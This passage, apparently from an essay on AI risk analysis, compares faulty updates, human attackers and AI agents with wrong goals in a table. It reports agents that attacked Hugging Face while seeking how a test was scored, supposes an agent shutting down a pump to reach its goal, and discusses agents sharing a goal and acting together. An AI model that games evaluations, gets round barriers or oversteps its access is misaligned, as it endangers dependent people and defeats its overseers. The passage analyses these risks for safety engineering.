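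Some security analysts prefer to leave probability out of their definitions because they think it does not suit deliberate acts. Kaplan and Garrick's three questions avoid this disagreement because they apply equally to accidents and attacks. It is more useful to distinguish sources of harm by whether they adapt when someone tries to stop them.

| Source of harm | Wants to hurt people? | Adapts to defences? | Best evidence about the danger |
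|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | No | No | Past failure rates and tests before release |
| Human attacker | Often | Yes | Motives, skills and available targets |
| AI agent with the wrong goal | Not necessarily | Often | What it does when something blocks its goal, and what it can reach |

An AI agent pursuing the wrong goal resembles both a faulty product and a human attacker. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently seeking information about how the test was scored, so they were more like a faulty product than an enemy. But they also looked for a way around an obstacle, as a burglar would. Past failure rates would be a poor guide to such a system because, as Cox argues about human attackers, a new barrier may lead it to try something it has never done before.

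A safety engineer can leave open the philosophical question of whether an AI system has intentions. If a system would shut down a pump to reach its goal, the people who depend on the pump are in danger whether or not the system means to harm them. Asking only whether the system is hostile could therefore give false reassurance.

Agents running on the same model may also share the same wrong goal, so many could act on it together without having to recruit one another as human conspirators do. Limits on what the agents can access would still work if the agents cannot change those limits.
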